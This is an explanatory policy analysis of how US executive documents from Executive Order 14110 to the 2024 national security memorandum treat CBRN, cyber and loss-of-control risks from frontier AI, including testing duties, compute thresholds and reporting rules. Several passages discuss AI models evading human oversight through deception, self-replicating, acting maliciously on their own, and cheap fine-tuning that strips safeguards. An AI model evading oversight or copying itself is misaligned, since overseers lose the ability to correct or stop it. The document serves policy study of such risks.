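# US federal AI priority domains from Executive Order 14110 to the 2025 AI Action Plan

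## The documents, the agencies and how emphasis can be read

The United States has no comprehensive federal law on the safety of advanced AI, and federal policy on the gravest harms comes mainly from the executive branch. Between October 2023 and July 2025, it issued an executive order, a national security memorandum, a departmental statement and an action plan, all of which touch on serious risks from the most capable AI models. The harms that come up most are weapons of mass destruction, cyberattack, and AI systems that escape human control. A priority domain is a kind of harm that a federal document singles out for testing, guidance or other action.

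The presidency changed hands in January 2025, partway through this series of documents. Federal attention may then have narrowed to demonstrable misuse, such as a model helping a hacker, at the expense of risks that are harder to show, such as loss of control. Judging whether it did depends partly on what each type of document can do, because the same sentence carries different weight in an executive order than in an action plan.

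### Four kinds of document

An executive order is a written, numbered instruction from the president to the executive branch. It draws on powers that the Constitution or an act of Congress gives the president, and within those powers it binds agencies as law does. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, did not cover the independent regulators, including the Federal Trade Commission (section 3(a) in AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, 2023). (AGORA is an archive of AI laws and policy documents at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, or CSET.) An order can put duties on a company only where a statute already lets the president do so. It cannot appropriate money, which only Congress can do, so an agency with a new task may have to staff it from its existing budget.

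A national security memorandum has much the same legal force. The president signs it to direct the departments that handle defense, intelligence and related matters. Parts may be classified. The AI memorandum of 24 October 2024 has a classified annex that covers adversaries' use of AI, among other topics, according to the public text in AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024).

A departmental statement is weaker. In it, a cabinet secretary announces what the department, or one of its offices, will work on. Staff will normally follow it because the secretary runs the department, but it places no legal duty on anyone outside. The Commerce Department's June 2025 statement on the federal AI testing body is an example.

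An action plan sets out what an administration intends to do. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) lists its individual items under the heading "Recommended Policy Actions" and names a lead agency for many of them. To carry out an item, the agency still needs legal authority and funds from outside the plan.

All of these documents are easy to undo. A new president can revoke an order or a memorandum by signing another document, and President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. Because the work agencies had already done under the order remained, he issued a further order three days later telling officials to review that work and suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy. Revoking one document doesn't automatically revoke another that grew out of it. AGORA lists the 2024 memorandum as enacted, although it labels the 2023 order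 that called for it "defunct". An archive's labels aren't legal rulings. A departmental statement lasts until the secretary or a successor says something different, and a new president can stop following an action plan without revoking it.

Acts of Congress are much harder to change, because a president cannot repeal them by signing an order. In *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA*, the Emerging Technology Observatory, the CSET project that publishes the archive, quotes a section of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2025 that requires the director of the National Security Agency to establish an AI Security Center within 90 days.

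### The agencies

A handful of bodies do most of the work:

- The Department of Commerce, which deals with trade and industry, has charge of most civilian testing of AI models.
- The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency within Commerce, develops measurement methods and technical standards, which companies mostly adopt by choice.
- NIST's AI testing body has had three names: the AI Safety Institute (AISI), from June 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and from autumn 2026 the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).
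- The Department of Energy (DOE) runs the national laboratories, including those that design nuclear weapons.
- The National Security Agency (NSA) collects foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive computer systems.
- The Department of Homeland Security helps the operators of power grids, water systems and other critical infrastructure to defend themselves.

### The vocabulary of testing

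CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Some documents write CBRNE to include explosives. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so a model can lose the label as better ones appear.

Executive Order 14110 defines red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". The testers usually act as adversaries, for instance by trying to get a model to give instructions it should refuse to give.

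Uplift is how much a model improves a person's ability to do a harmful task, compared with the tools that person already has. If 20 out of 100 novices can complete a laboratory procedure with a search engine and textbooks, and 30 out of 100 can when they also have the model, the uplift is 10 percentage points. A model can answer many questions about pathogens correctly and still provide no uplift, if the answers are all easy to find with a search engine. So a high score on a biology exam is weaker evidence of danger than a comparison showing that people succeed more often with the model than without it.

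Unclassified testing uses questions and methods that people without a security clearance may see. Classified testing lets government specialists compare a model's answers with secret knowledge, which matters most where the public literature leaves out the dangerous details. The 2024 memorandum put Commerce in charge of voluntary unclassified testing before release, made DOE responsible for nuclear risk, and told other agencies to build up classified testing in their own fields. This split makes emphasis hard to judge from outside, because the government could be working hard on a domain and leave almost no public trace.

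### What counts as emphasis

The federal documents list domains without ranking them by likelihood or severity, and the order of a list is a poor guide to either. Executive Order 14110 puts CBRN weapons first and cyber operations second when it defines the models of concern. The memorandum's list of risks for testing starts with cybersecurity, followed by biosecurity and chemical weapons. Neither document explains its order, so any ranking is the reader's inference.

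Some researchers have inferred priorities by counting. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) ranks the eight policy areas of Executive Order 14110 by the number of requirements and federal bodies the order assigns to each. The government's own use of AI, safety and security, and innovation and competition rank highest, and support for workers ranks lowest. The paper says this ranking gives only a "loose sense of priorities", which seems right because one demanding requirement can matter more than ten routine reports. Even the number of topics in a single document can be hard to establish. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024), which maps the same order onto a taxonomy of AI risks, gives 20 detailed categories in a figure caption and 16 in the text beside it.

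A more careful reading looks for five signs:

1. A definition names the domain. Naming costs little, but a legal definition can decide which models the rest of a document applies to.
2. The document tells an agency to act on the domain. Such an instruction to a named agency is a tasking, and "shall" makes a stronger one than "should" or "recommended".
3. The tasking has a deadline. A date lets outsiders check whether the agency delivered. The action plan's items on AI evaluation ask CAISI to host meetings at least twice a year, for example, but set no date for publishing its guidelines.
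4. Companies must report to the government on the domain. This is stronger evidence than the first three, since a reporting duty needs a legal basis and tends to meet resistance.
5. Money or staff follow. Here the evidence usually sits outside the document, in budgets, hiring and published test results, and it may take a year or more to appear.

A domain can show the first sign but little of the second. Executive Order 14110 created a legal category, the dual-use foundation model, for large, broadly trained models that could perform well at tasks posing a serious security risk. The last of the definition's three examples of such tasks is evading human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation. Section 4.1 gave the Secretary of Commerce 270 days, until 26 July 2024, to launch work on benchmarks for harmful capabilities, "such as in the areas of cybersecurity and biosecurity", but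 did not include evasion of control among its examples.

The omission does not prove neglect, because "such as" leaves the list open and the same section orders guidelines for red-teaming dual-use foundation models, a category defined partly by the ability to evade control. An official who wanted to work on deceptive models could have found permission there. But an official short of time could have completed the benchmark tasking without addressing deception, whereas leaving out cybersecurity would have been hard to defend.

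### Counting documents by risk

Close reading works for a few texts, but for hundreds, researchers have turned to automated coding. The most relevant attempt so far is *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026). It covers 684 federal documents from AGORA whose latest major activity fell between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. A language model had scored each document on 24 categories of risk from a taxonomy by the MIT AI Risk Initiative, a research group. A score of 1 means the document doesn't mention the risk; 2 means it mentions the risk briefly, without specific measures; 3 means it describes clear measures, typically in a paragraph or more.

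The scores can be summarized as breadth, the share of all 684 documents that mention a risk, and depth, the share of the documents mentioning it that score 3. For cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm, breadth is 112/684, or 16.4%, and depth is 48/112, or 42.9%. The table lists the categories closest to the federal priority domains, plus two common ones for comparison. The breadth percentages are calculated from the counts that Hung and colleagues report.

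| Risk category | Documents that mention it (breadth) | Documents with detailed measures | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security vulnerabilities of AI systems | 332 (48.5%) | 73 | 22.0% |
| Lack of capability or robustness | 261 (38.2%) | 71 | 27.2% |
| AI possessing dangerous capabilities | 123 (18.0%) | 40 | 32.5% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 (16.4%) | 48 | 42.9% |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | 38 (5.6%) | 10 | 26.3% |
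| Risks from several AI systems interacting | 9 (1.3%) | 1 | 11.1% |

On these figures, about three times as many documents mention misuse for cyberattack or weapons as mention AI pursuing its own goals, and the ratio is nearly five to one for documents that treat these topics in detail. The top row concerns attacks on AI systems, such as the theft of data from a model, and has little to do with the use of AI for hacking.

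An earlier count, which covered only laws, had a broadly similar result. ETO looked at 147 AI-related enactments by Congress between January 2020 and March 2025 and found that security was the most common risk concept, followed by reliability and then safety. ETO attributes security's lead to the many defense provisions in the collection.

Such counts offer limited evidence on whether the priority domains have narrowed. The published totals pool six years and three presidential terms, so they can't show a change between one administration and the next, and they stop before the federal documents of mid-2026. The categories also fit the priority domains badly. Cyberattack, biological weapons and autonomous weapons share a row, and "dangerous capabilities" combines deception and self-replication with help for weapon makers.

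The count also gives a major executive order the same weight as a narrow provision and includes bills that never passed alongside laws in force. It omits classified texts, which probably skews it most in the domains discussed here.

Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 coded the full set of documents. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* reports that researchers chose it after a pilot that compared five language models with six human reviewers on just six documents. The MIT AI Risk Initiative warns that the model tends to record coverage of a risk wherever a text uses the language of governance. The appendix by Hung and colleagues also swaps the descriptions for the cyberattack label and the fraud and scams label, which looks like a mistake in the table. If the counts were swapped as well, the figures for cyberattack and weapons would be 160 mentions and 62 detailed treatments, which would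 widen the gap with AI pursuing its own goals.

The more basic limit is that text counts capture roughly the first two signs of emphasis and miss the last two. For *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 specialists while building a tool that scores AI policies by their aims. Several warned that a policy's effect depends on funding, enforcement and years of implementation, none of which the wording reveals, and one wanted every scoring sheet to include a line on enforcement.

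### Timeline

- 30 October 2023: Executive Order 14110 (President Biden).
- 24 October 2024: National Security Memorandum on AI (President Biden).
- 20 January 2025: Executive Order 14148, revoking Executive Order 14110 among others (President Trump).
- 23 January 2025: Executive Order 14179 (President Trump).
- 3 June 2025: Commerce Department statement on CAISI.
- 23 July 2025: America's AI Action Plan (White House).
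- June 2026: executive order on frontier models (President Trump).
- October 2026: federal guidance on control incidents.

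## Executive Order 14110, October 2023

Executive Order 14110 is the obvious baseline for any claim that federal attention later narrowed, because it came first and one of its definitions listed loss of control alongside weapons of mass destruction and hacking. However, the order assigned agencies much more work on some of these risks than on others.

### The definition in section 3(k)

The term "dual-use" usually describes technology with both civilian and military applications. Section 3(k) of the official text, the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), sets five conditions for a dual-use foundation model:

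1. The model "is trained on broad data". A chatbot trained on a large share of the public internet would qualify, and a program trained only on chess games would not.
2. It "generally uses self-supervision", meaning that it learns by predicting missing parts of its data, such as the next word of a text, without people labeling the examples.
3. It has at least tens of billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.
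4. It is useful across a wide range of contexts.
5. It performs very well, or someone could easily modify it to perform very well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, national economic security, or national public health or safety.

The definition gives three examples of such tasks: substantially lowering the barrier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use CBRN weapons; enabling powerful offensive cyber operations by automatically finding and exploiting vulnerabilities in a wide range of targets; and permitting "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation".

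These examples follow the words "such as", so the list is illustrative. A model that was very good at disrupting payment systems could meet the definition by posing a risk to national economic security, even if it could not help anyone make a weapon.

A model stays in the category even if it has safeguards, such as training to refuse dangerous requests. Scharre, Fist and colleagues (2023), who annotated the order for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, attributed this to the low cost of removing safeguards. Training a foundation model can cost tens of millions of dollars, but modifying it afterwards to remove the refusals may cost only a few hundred.

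The order's three examples differ in what a tester would have to show. For CBRN weapons, the tester would have to show how much a model helps people who lack expertise, which is close to the idea of uplift. For cyber operations, the wording concerns the power and reach of the automated attack, whoever launches it. For evasion of control, the text doesn't specify who does the evading. It is usually read to mean that the model itself escapes oversight, but it could also describe a tool that helps a person hide from oversight. A model that openly copied itself to another server would fall outside this example, which requires deception or obfuscation.

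In November 2023, none of the three risks was well demonstrated. Scharre called them all "somewhat speculative" but noted that the best models of the time showed early signs of the relevant abilities. The difference between misuse, which can be demonstrated, and loss of control, which can't, was therefore less clear when officials drafted the order than it later became.

### What agencies had to do in each domain

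The table lists the main work in each domain. The order sets deadlines as a number of days from 30 October 2023, so the dates here are calculated.

| Domain | Main provisions | Lead departments | Main dated work |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | Section 4.4; parts of 4.1 and 4.7 | Homeland Security, Defense, Energy | Contract for a National Academies study (27 February 2024); report to the president (27 April 2024); model evaluation plan (26 July 2024) |
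| Cyber and critical infrastructure | Section 4.3; parts of 4.1 and 4.2 | Homeland Security, Defense, Treasury, Commerce | Infrastructure risk assessments (28 January 2024, then yearly); report for financial firms (28 March 2024); defensive pilot projects (27 April 2024) |
| Evasion of human control | No section of its own; part of the reporting list in 4.2 | None named | None specific to the domain |

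Section 4.4 covers CBRN threats, "with a particular focus on biological weapons". It told Homeland Security to evaluate how people could misuse AI to develop such weapons, consult AI companies and outside evaluators, and recommend ways to regulate or oversee models that could pose this risk. The Defense Department had to commission a National Academies study on how AI could increase biosecurity risks, how it could reduce them, and the security implications of training models on federally held biological data. Most of the rest of section 4.4 deals with screening synthetic DNA orders, which the 2025 action plan also addresses.

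Officials paid particular attention to biological risks that year. In July 2023, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, testified to the Senate that a straightforward extrapolation of existing systems implied that bioweapons efforts would accelerate dramatically within two to three years. Bill Drexel, one of the CNAS annotators, cited this testimony. He thought it was too early to know whether Amodei was right, but saw the order as a sign that the government was taking the threat seriously.

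In addition to written assessments, Section 4.1(b) required the Department of Energy to plan and build tools for testing whether a model's outputs could pose nuclear, nonproliferation, biological, chemical, critical-infrastructure or energy-security threats. The tools also had to work on "near-term extrapolations" of current capabilities, so that they wouldn't be outdated by the time they were ready. The list of threats doesn't include evasion of control, but it is only a minimum.

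The order also has a section on cybersecurity, much of which covers the use of AI in critical infrastructure and cyber defense rather than hacking by AI models. Agencies responsible for critical infrastructure had to assess how using AI in systems such as power grids and water systems might expose them to failures, physical attacks or cyberattacks. Homeland Security was to write guidelines for operators, and the White House was then to coordinate efforts to make suitable parts of the guidelines mandatory. Defense and Homeland Security each had to run a pilot project that used AI to find and fix flaws in government software.

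The provision closest to the danger in the definition is section 4.2(c). It required Commerce to propose rules under which American cloud companies would report any foreign customer training a large model that could be used for malicious cyber activity. Fist, another of the annotators, noticed that the interim test required both a very large training run and a very large cluster, so a foreign developer could avoid a report by training the same model on a smaller cluster for longer.

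Even where a domain had clear assignments, the work could fall short. In *DHS Needs to Improve Risk Assessment Guidance for Critical Infrastructure Sectors* (2024), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the infrastructure assessments and found fault with the guidance Homeland Security had given the agencies carrying them out.

Evasion of control got much less. Its clearest trace is an interim list in section 4.2(a)(i)(C), which applied until NIST issued guidance on red-teaming. Developers had to give the government the results of any red-team tests they had conducted on four subjects:

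- lowering the barrier for non-state actors to develop, acquire or use biological weapons
- discovering software vulnerabilities and developing ways to exploit them
- using software or tools to influence real or virtual events
- self-replication or propagation

The last two concern control. A model that can copy itself to other machines is harder to shut down, and one that operates software can cause harm without a person carrying out each step. The list omits deception, which is central to the definition's example. The duty covered only tests that a company had chosen to run, so a developer that had never tested for self-replication had no results to report.

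The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes "an apparent shift in focus" from AI safety under the 2023 order to AI security. The order's taskings only partly support that description. Most of the section 4 tasks with deadlines that addressed severe harms already concerned weapons, hacking and infrastructure. The order did address loss of control, but only to a limited extent, so a later document could drop the subject entirely and cancel very little scheduled work.

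### The three domains among the eight principles

The order covered far more than catastrophic risk. Section 2 sets out eight principles, in shortened form:

1. AI must be safe and secure.
2. The country should promote responsible innovation, competition and collaboration.
3. AI development should support American workers.
4. AI policy must advance equity and civil rights.
5. The government must protect consumers.
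6. It must protect privacy and civil liberties.
7. It must manage the risks of its own use of AI and build up its expertise.
8. The United States should lead internationally.

All three priority domains fall mainly under the safety and security principle, which also covers reliability and the labeling of AI-generated content. The principle lists biotechnology, cybersecurity and critical infrastructure as pressing security risks, followed by "other national security dangers". The order's opening purpose statement lists fraud, discrimination, bias, disinformation, lost jobs, weaker competition and risks to national security. Neither passage explicitly mentions a model escaping control, though the hope that testing will help systems "function as intended" could be read to include this.

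Much of the order's detail had little to do with the three domains. Section 5 alone covers visas for AI specialists, patent guidance, shared computing for researchers and a program to train 500 new scientists by 2025. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* still counts safety and security among the order's three most heavily covered policy areas, so the severe harms were also a substantial concern.

Later policy could be narrower than the order in two ways. It could drop civil rights, workers and consumers while keeping all three priority domains, or it could keep CBRN and cyber but drop evasion of control. Only the second is evidence about whether officials turned away from harms that are hard to demonstrate.

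### The compute thresholds

Nobody can apply the definition's capability test to a model that doesn't exist yet. The reporting duty was meant to cover planned training runs as well as finished models, so it needed something measurable in advance. The order used compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. Until Commerce set its own technical conditions, section 4.2(b) applied these:

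- any model trained with more than 10^26 operations
- any model trained mainly on biological sequence data with more than 10^23 operations
- any computing cluster in a single data center with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations a second for AI training and fast connections between its machines (over 100 gigabits a second)

The thresholds for models measure a total, and the threshold for clusters measures a speed. Dividing one by the other gives the shortest time in which a cluster exactly at the limit could train a model that reaches the general threshold:

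10^26 operations ÷ 10^20 operations per second = 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days.

Real training runs never reach the theoretical maximum speed, because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. Fist assumed that a typical run reaches 30% of the maximum, so this one would take about 39 days. He estimated that the cluster would have around 50,000 of the best AI chips of late 2023.

| Training run | Operations | Share of general threshold | Time at theoretical peak | Time at 30% of peak |
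|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (from leaked information) | 2 × 10^25 | 20% | 2.3 days | 7.7 days |
| General threshold | 10^26 | 100% | 11.6 days | 38.6 days |
| Biological threshold | 10^23 | 0.1% | 17 minutes | 56 minutes |

OpenAI hadn't published the compute for GPT-4, then the strongest model, so the table uses Scharre's figure, which comes from leaks. The figure fits officials' statements at the time that they had set the general threshold to catch future models and leave out existing ones. Scharre also reported that the compute used for large models was doubling about every 10 months. At that rate, a fivefold increase takes roughly 23 months. Counting from GPT-4's release in March 2023, the frontier would have reached the threshold around February 2025, just after President Trump revoked the order.

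Consistent with this, Commerce stated in September 2024 that the general threshold still exceeded "all or virtually all models in use", citing a tracker of large models by Epoch AI, a research group that estimates training compute.

The biological threshold is a thousand times lower. On the same assumptions, about 50 chips could reach it in 39 days, so it is within range of organizations far smaller than the leading AI companies. According to Fist, the aim was to catch specialized biology models, which he considered a clear near-term route to serious harm. He cited a well-known paper in which researchers ran a system for finding medicines in reverse. The order set no lower threshold for models trained mainly on code or for models that showed signs of deceiving their testers.

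The reporting thresholds don't fully match the definition in section 3(k). Scharre gave GPT-4 as an example of the kind of model the definition was meant to cover, but by his figure it used only a fifth of the compute that triggered reporting. A specialized biology model could cross its threshold without being general or large enough to meet the definition.

### The Homeland Security report on CBRN threats

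Homeland Security's Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office completed its report in late April 2024, about when it was due. The 24-page document became public on 21 June, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site.

The office worried most that known gaps in biological and chemical security rules, combined with wider use of AI, could make dangerous research outcomes more likely, whether deliberate or accidental. Getting access to a laboratory was still an obstacle for anyone planning an attack. But cloud laboratories, which customers operate remotely, might let someone develop parts of a weapon unnoticed, as Defense One's *DHS details how AI could amplify biological, chemical threats* (2024) reports.

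The office also found weaknesses on the testing side. AI companies took varied approaches to safety and had uneven access to specialists in chemical and biological threats, and the country had no overarching legal framework for AI research. Its recommendations, as reported in FedScoop's *DHS releases AI chemical safety recommendations, building off voluntary White House pledges*, included:

- criteria for keeping sensitive data, such as sequences linked to how a pathogen causes disease, out of public databases that AI developers could use for training
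- standard test questions for language models, with thresholds for "unacceptably dangerous responses"
- identity checks on customers for high-risk tools and services
- a standard framework for outside testing before a model's release and for reporting hazards afterwards
- training on specific threat materials for red-teamers who pass background checks or hold security clearances

In Scott Nover's *How the Department of Homeland Security's WMD office sees the AI threat*, Mary Ellen Callahan, who led the office, said the emphasis was on chemistry and biology because AI-assisted work in those fields was further along and some models already contained relevant chemical and biological information. The Energy Department was preparing a separate classified report on nuclear and radiological threats.

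Callahan said that studying AI more closely had made her "more sanguine", because physically making a weapon remained hard and there were many points at which to stop an attacker. Neither reason depends on measurements of how much AI helps an attacker.

The order had asked for recommendations on regulating or overseeing these models. Callahan said her department wasn't seeking new powers or regulations "in the first instance", and preferred to use voluntary commitments and existing laws such as export controls. Although the order's instructions were most detailed in this domain, the main public report's findings were not binding, and they led to proposals for guidance and further coordination, with no new duties for companies.

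### The reporting duty and the proposed rule

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which handles export controls and studies of the defense industry, began collecting information on 26 January 2024, two days before the department's deadline. It sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning potential dual-use foundation models.

The bureau then proposed turning this one-off survey into a regular duty. Under the rule published in the Federal Register (2024) on 11 September, the process would have gone as follows:

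1. Each quarter, a company would notify the bureau if it was carrying out, or planned within six months, a training run above 10^26 operations or the acquisition of a cluster above the size threshold.
2. The bureau would send questions about training plans, security, ownership of the model's weights (its trained parameters), red-team results and other safety matters.
3. The company would have 30 days to answer, 14 days to correct an incomplete answer and seven days to reply to requests for clarification.
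4. A company with nothing new to report would confirm that for seven quarters in a row before it could stop.

The proposal raised the order's interim threshold for cluster connection speed from 100 to 300 gigabits a second and left out the requirement that the machines share one data center. Models trained mainly on biological data would get a separate survey.

The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them well-resourced technology firms. It expected responding to take them a combined 5,000 hours a year, or about 330 hours each if there were 15. The law made their answers confidential, so the public would have learned little from them directly.

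The proposal treated loss of control oddly. The draft regulation repeated the full definition, including evasion of control, but the required questions mentioned red-team results only in general terms. The interim list of four test subjects, which included self-replication, appeared in the explanation of why the government needed the information. There, the bureau said it was concerned that foreign adversaries or non-state actors might use the models against the United States, and it treated self-replication mostly as a capability that an enemy could exploit. A separate passage on unpredictable models was about accidents in products such as military equipment.

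### Two objections and the replies

The administration based the reporting duty on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that helps the president ensure that industry can meet national defense needs. Critics argued that this stretched the act. They said a permanent duty to report safety tests on commercial software was a form of regulation, and that Congress should decide whether to create it.

The bureau had a fairly strong argument that it could require companies to answer its questions. The act lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", including for studies of whether American industry can support national defense, which the act defines to include homeland security. The bureau already ran mandatory surveys of other industries under the same authority. It added that makers of military aircraft, sensors and cybersecurity software were starting to depend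 on AI, so the government needed to know which models were available, reliable and well protected.

That argument is strongest for questions about who is building large models and how well they guard them. It is weaker for test results on a model that no defense company plans to use, so for those the bureau had to rely on the danger of enemies using the model. Scharre noted that the order required reports but no government approval before release, and did not specify what would happen if officials judged a company's safeguards inadequate. The duty is therefore lighter than critics of regulation feared, but also less useful for stopping a dangerous release.

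The other objection was that compute is a poor proxy for danger. In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, Omaar (2024) criticized the use of computing thresholds. Vivek Chilukuri, another of the CNAS annotators, warned more generally that rules built on specific technical thresholds risk becoming outdated. Also, if a few hundred dollars of extra training can remove a model's safeguards, the model can become much more dangerous with almost no change in its total compute.

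Scharre replied that the order had allowed for changes in the technology by directing Commerce to update the thresholds as needed. Compute also has a practical advantage, because a company knows roughly how much it will use before training starts but may not discover a model's capabilities until months later. This rough measure can be good enough for deciding when to ask questions, but it clearly isn't good enough for judging how dangerous a model is, which is why the order also called for red-team results.

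Even an updated threshold, if high enough to exempt existing models, would miss a smaller model that turns out to be unusually good at hacking or deception. The order set a lower threshold only for biology.

### Revocation on 20 January 2025

In December 2024, agencies still had work to do under the order. Axios' *What's next for the AI executive order* (2024) listed tasks due in the last weeks of the Biden administration, including addressing the most serious CBRN risks in federal data by January. Others were due after the change of president, including at least four new AI research institutes by April 2025.

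President Trump revoked the order through Executive Order 14148, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (White House, 2025). Executive Order 14110 is one of 78 items listed there, between an order about vaccination requirements and one about sanctions connected to the West Bank. The statement of purpose in Executive Order 14148 criticizes diversity programs, border policy and climate policy, but doesn't mention AI. The revocation is therefore weak evidence of what the new administration thought about any of the three priority domains.

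Most immediately, agencies lost the presidential instruction and deadlines to finish their remaining work. The bureau hadn't issued a final reporting rule, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie's *United States*, and the presidential order that required one was gone. This was probably the biggest loss among the measures covering all three domains, because the reporting duty was the order's only requirement that companies disclose tests of self-replication.

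Several things survived:

- The Defense Production Act remained law. Commerce held its survey powers under an earlier order, Executive Order 13603, which wasn't on the list, so a future president could restart the reporting without new legislation.
- The AI Safety Institute stayed open. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Trump's Week One Actions on AI* explains that Commerce had created it under its own longstanding authority, and that staff could continue unless the president directed otherwise. The advocacy group also warned that the institute had lost an important justification for its work.
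- The national emergency over malicious cyber activity, which President Obama declared in 2015, continued. Executive Order 14110 had amended the order that declared it, and President Trump confirmed in a White House letter to Congress on 17 March 2025 that the emergency remained in effect.
- President Biden's January 2025 order on AI infrastructure was not among those revoked that day, according to *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration's AI EO*, a client alert by the law firm Wiley.

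Reports that agencies had already published, such as the one on CBRN threats, also remained, but no presidential order now required anyone to act on them. Executive Order 14148 required two White House policy directors to review everything agencies had done under the revoked orders and to rescind, replace or amend it as appropriate. It also gave the national security adviser 45 days to recommend which Biden-era national security memoranda to rescind, which put the October 2024 AI memorandum under review.

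## The National Security Memorandum on AI, October 2024

Executive Order 14110 included evasion of human control in a definition but gave no agency the job of testing for it. The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (NSM-25), which President Biden signed a year later, on 24 October 2024, came closer to assigning that job. Section 3.3 divides the testing of private companies' models among AISI, the Department of Energy, the NSA and Homeland Security. AISI's share includes "system autonomy", roughly the risk that a model does harm by acting on its own.

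Most of the memorandum is about other matters, such as visas for AI specialists, government computing, foreign espionage and the government's own use of AI. It keeps the 2023 order's definitions, so "dual-use foundation model" means the same in both documents. It adds a definition of AI safety that covers malicious use, accidents and "unintended behavior of AI models".

### Who tests what

The memorandum made AISI, a small civilian body, the government's main point of contact with AI developers. AISI had to build a lasting capability for voluntary, unclassified testing of frontier models before release, covering cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons, system autonomy and "other risks as appropriate". Where appropriate, the testing also had to address risks to human rights, civil rights and civil liberties, including privacy, discrimination and freedom of expression.

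The memorandum assigned nuclear risk to the Department of Energy. It gave the department's National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which is responsible for nuclear weapons, 120 days (until 21 February 2025) to "seek to develop" rapid tests of AI models for nuclear and radiological risks. The NNSA needed facilities for classified and unclassified work, automated tests that staff would keep up to date, and an interface for human red-teamers to probe models. It also had to arrange the technical and legal means of transferring companies' models to those facilities quickly and securely.

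The NSA also had 120 days to develop classified tests of how much a model could speed up offensive cyber operations if misused. AISI kept responsibility for unclassified cyber testing, so both agencies would examine the same risk, but only the NSA could draw on classified knowledge of real attacks.

Classified testing for chemical and biological weapons had a slower timetable. Energy, Homeland Security and AISI had 210 days, until 22 May 2025, to write a roadmap. Energy then had until 21 July, day 270, to set up a pilot project with suitable facilities. The roadmap had to include safeguards so that nobody would mistake the evaluations for weapons development. A government laboratory that tests whether a model can help make a pathogen more dangerous may look to other countries like one that is making such a pathogen.

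The memorandum also set more additional tasks for chemical and biological risks than for any other risk. For example, several agencies had to support better screening of synthetic DNA orders, and the National Science Foundation had to bring universities and publishers together to agree on how to publish biological and chemical models that someone could misuse.

Any agency that ran or funded safety tests, in any domain, had to share the results with AISI within 30 days of finishing, subject to secrecy rules. If AISI or another agency concluded that someone could use a model to significantly harm public safety, AISI would tell the developer and recommend changes. Developers didn't have to accept these changes or submit their models for testing. In this respect the memorandum was weaker than the 2023 order, which imposed a reporting duty.

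### Where autonomy appears and where it doesn't

The memorandum doesn't define system autonomy. The term is close to the 2023 order's evasion of human control, but neither fully covers the other. A model that copied itself without any deception would probably count only as a system autonomy risk. A model that hid its abilities from its testers would fit the order's example but might not count as autonomous if it did nothing else on its own. Section 3.3 doesn't mention models that deceive their overseers.

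Section 3.3 lists risks in several places, and the lists don't match:

| Risk | AISI's general testing role | AISI's tests of at least two models | AISI's guidance for developers | Classified testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Named | Named | How to measure the capability | NSA |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Named | Named | How to measure the capability | Roadmap, then an Energy pilot |
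| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Nuclear risk left to Energy | Not named | Not named | Energy |
| Models acting harmfully on their own | Named | Named | Not named | Not named |
| Models that automate the building of other dangerous models | Not named | Named | Not named | Not named |
| Harassment and impersonation | Not named | Not named | How to address them | Not named |
| Civil rights, privacy and discrimination | Where appropriate | Not named | Not named | Not named |

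The memorandum covers control most fully where it orders AISI to test at least two frontier models before their release, within 180 days (by 22 April 2025). Besides cyber, biological and chemical capabilities, the tests had to assess whether a model could "autonomously carry out malicious behavior" and whether it could automate the development and deployment of other models with dangerous capabilities. For instance, a model with little biological knowledge but strong engineering skills might train a specialized model with extensive biological knowledge. Automating development in this way goes beyond the self-replication on the 2023 order's interim list, which only produces copies of the same model.

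"Malicious behavior" is ambiguous, though. If a criminal gives a model one instruction and it runs an entire hacking campaign on its own, the model is acting autonomously and maliciously, but a person chose to launch the attack. If the model starts the campaign against its operator's wishes, the operator has lost control of it. AISI could have met the deadline by testing only for the first case, so the tasking allowed loss-of-control tests but did not clearly require them.

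By the same date, AISI had to issue guidance for developers on risks from dual-use foundation models. The guidance had to explain how to measure capabilities relevant to biological weapons, chemical weapons and automated cyberattacks, and how to address "societal risks" such as harassment and impersonation. It also had to cover general topics such as preventing misuse and checking whether safeguards work. The list is open-ended, so AISI could have added autonomy, but the memorandum did not require it to explain how to measure whether a model could act harmfully on its own.

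The classified taskings omit autonomy, and the memorandum doesn't explain why. The reason may be innocent. In 2024 the government probably had few secrets about models escaping supervision that classified tests could use. That can't explain the gap in the guidance, which was meant for companies and needed no secrets. Methods for measuring autonomy may have been less mature, but that would also have been a good reason to order work on them.

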